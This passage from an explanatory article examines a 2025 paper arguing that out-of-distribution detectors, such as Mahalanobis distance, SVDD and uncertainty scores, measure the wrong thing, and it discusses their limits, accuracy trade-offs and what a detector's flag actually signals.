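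### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores won't solve the underlying problem. The paper mainly concerns detectors that use a classifier trained on familiar classes. Some of these detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. Neither kind measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

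In one test, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its training had not required any feature that separates dogs from cats, so the two had nearly the same features, and the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537. SVDD would fail in the same way on this network's features, because no score computed from them can separate inputs whose features coincide. On raw measurements, SVDD would have this problem only if the engineer had left out the measurement that distinguishes novel inputs from normal ones.

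Larger networks have richer features, but these solve only part of the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar photographs to test how well the features separate the two. Even with features from the largest version of DINOv2, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on photographs of new categories. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

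A classifier's uncertainty about the label can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is unsure which one to name even though the photograph is familiar. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar photographs.

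The argument extends to detectors that model the normal data directly. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, where normal inputs have a mean of 0, unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the normal data is centred at 0, and distance from that centre gives an AUROC of 0.86. A centre far below 0 fits the normal data badly, but distance from it ranks inputs from lowest to highest, which raises the AUROC to 0.92. SVDD would place its centre near 0, because normal data alone cannot show that unfamiliar inputs will be higher.

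The best reply, which this example also suggests, is that nobody can calculate the probability that an input comes from another distribution without assuming something about that distribution. If unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly, Bayes' rule makes low density under the normal data the right criterion, as the first section showed. This assumption is open to criticism because what counts as "evenly" depends on how the engineer measures the features. Values spread evenly on a linear scale are not even on a logarithmic one. But the alternatives also need assumptions. Li and colleagues regard an extra "anything else" class as the most natural remedy for classifiers, but it requires representative examples of unfamiliar inputs, which they concede is often unrealistic.

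Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not show whether the deployed model will handle an input badly, which matters more to many users than whether the input is unfamiliar.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs doesn't prevent a model's mistakes on familiar ones. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a language model judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other and was right 96.3% of the time on familiar pairs. If it processed a million pairs, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, it would make about 37,000 mistakes on the familiar ones. A detector that caught every unfamiliar pair would prevent at most 1,000 mistakes, less than 3% of the total.

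Conversely, a model can handle an odd input well. A good medical classifier should still work on scans from another hospital, and a digit reader trained on handwriting should ideally cope with print. Li and colleagues note that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes, so a detector that flags them works against that aim. They also found that training a network to be uncertain about unusual images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than 10 percentage points. Similarly, the painted lines in the driving simulator set off some alarms in runs where the car did not crash.

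A flag can still be useful without predicting a mistake. The sentence-pair model's 3.7% error rate was measured on familiar pairs, and a user can decide whether that rate is acceptable. Nobody has measured the error rate on unfamiliar pairs, and it could be much higher. In the driving simulator, for example, distance estimates became far less accurate in heavy rain. A flag means that the measured accuracy may no longer apply, which is a good reason to check the input or switch to a fallback.

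An input that the detector accepts may still be unfamiliar or unsafe, and someone can deliberately make a harmful input resemble normal data closely enough to pass. The user needs a different signal to find familiar inputs that the classifier is likely to label wrongly, such as a photograph of several objects. The classifier's uncertainty about the label is a reasonable choice, though it is a poor way to recognise unfamiliar inputs.
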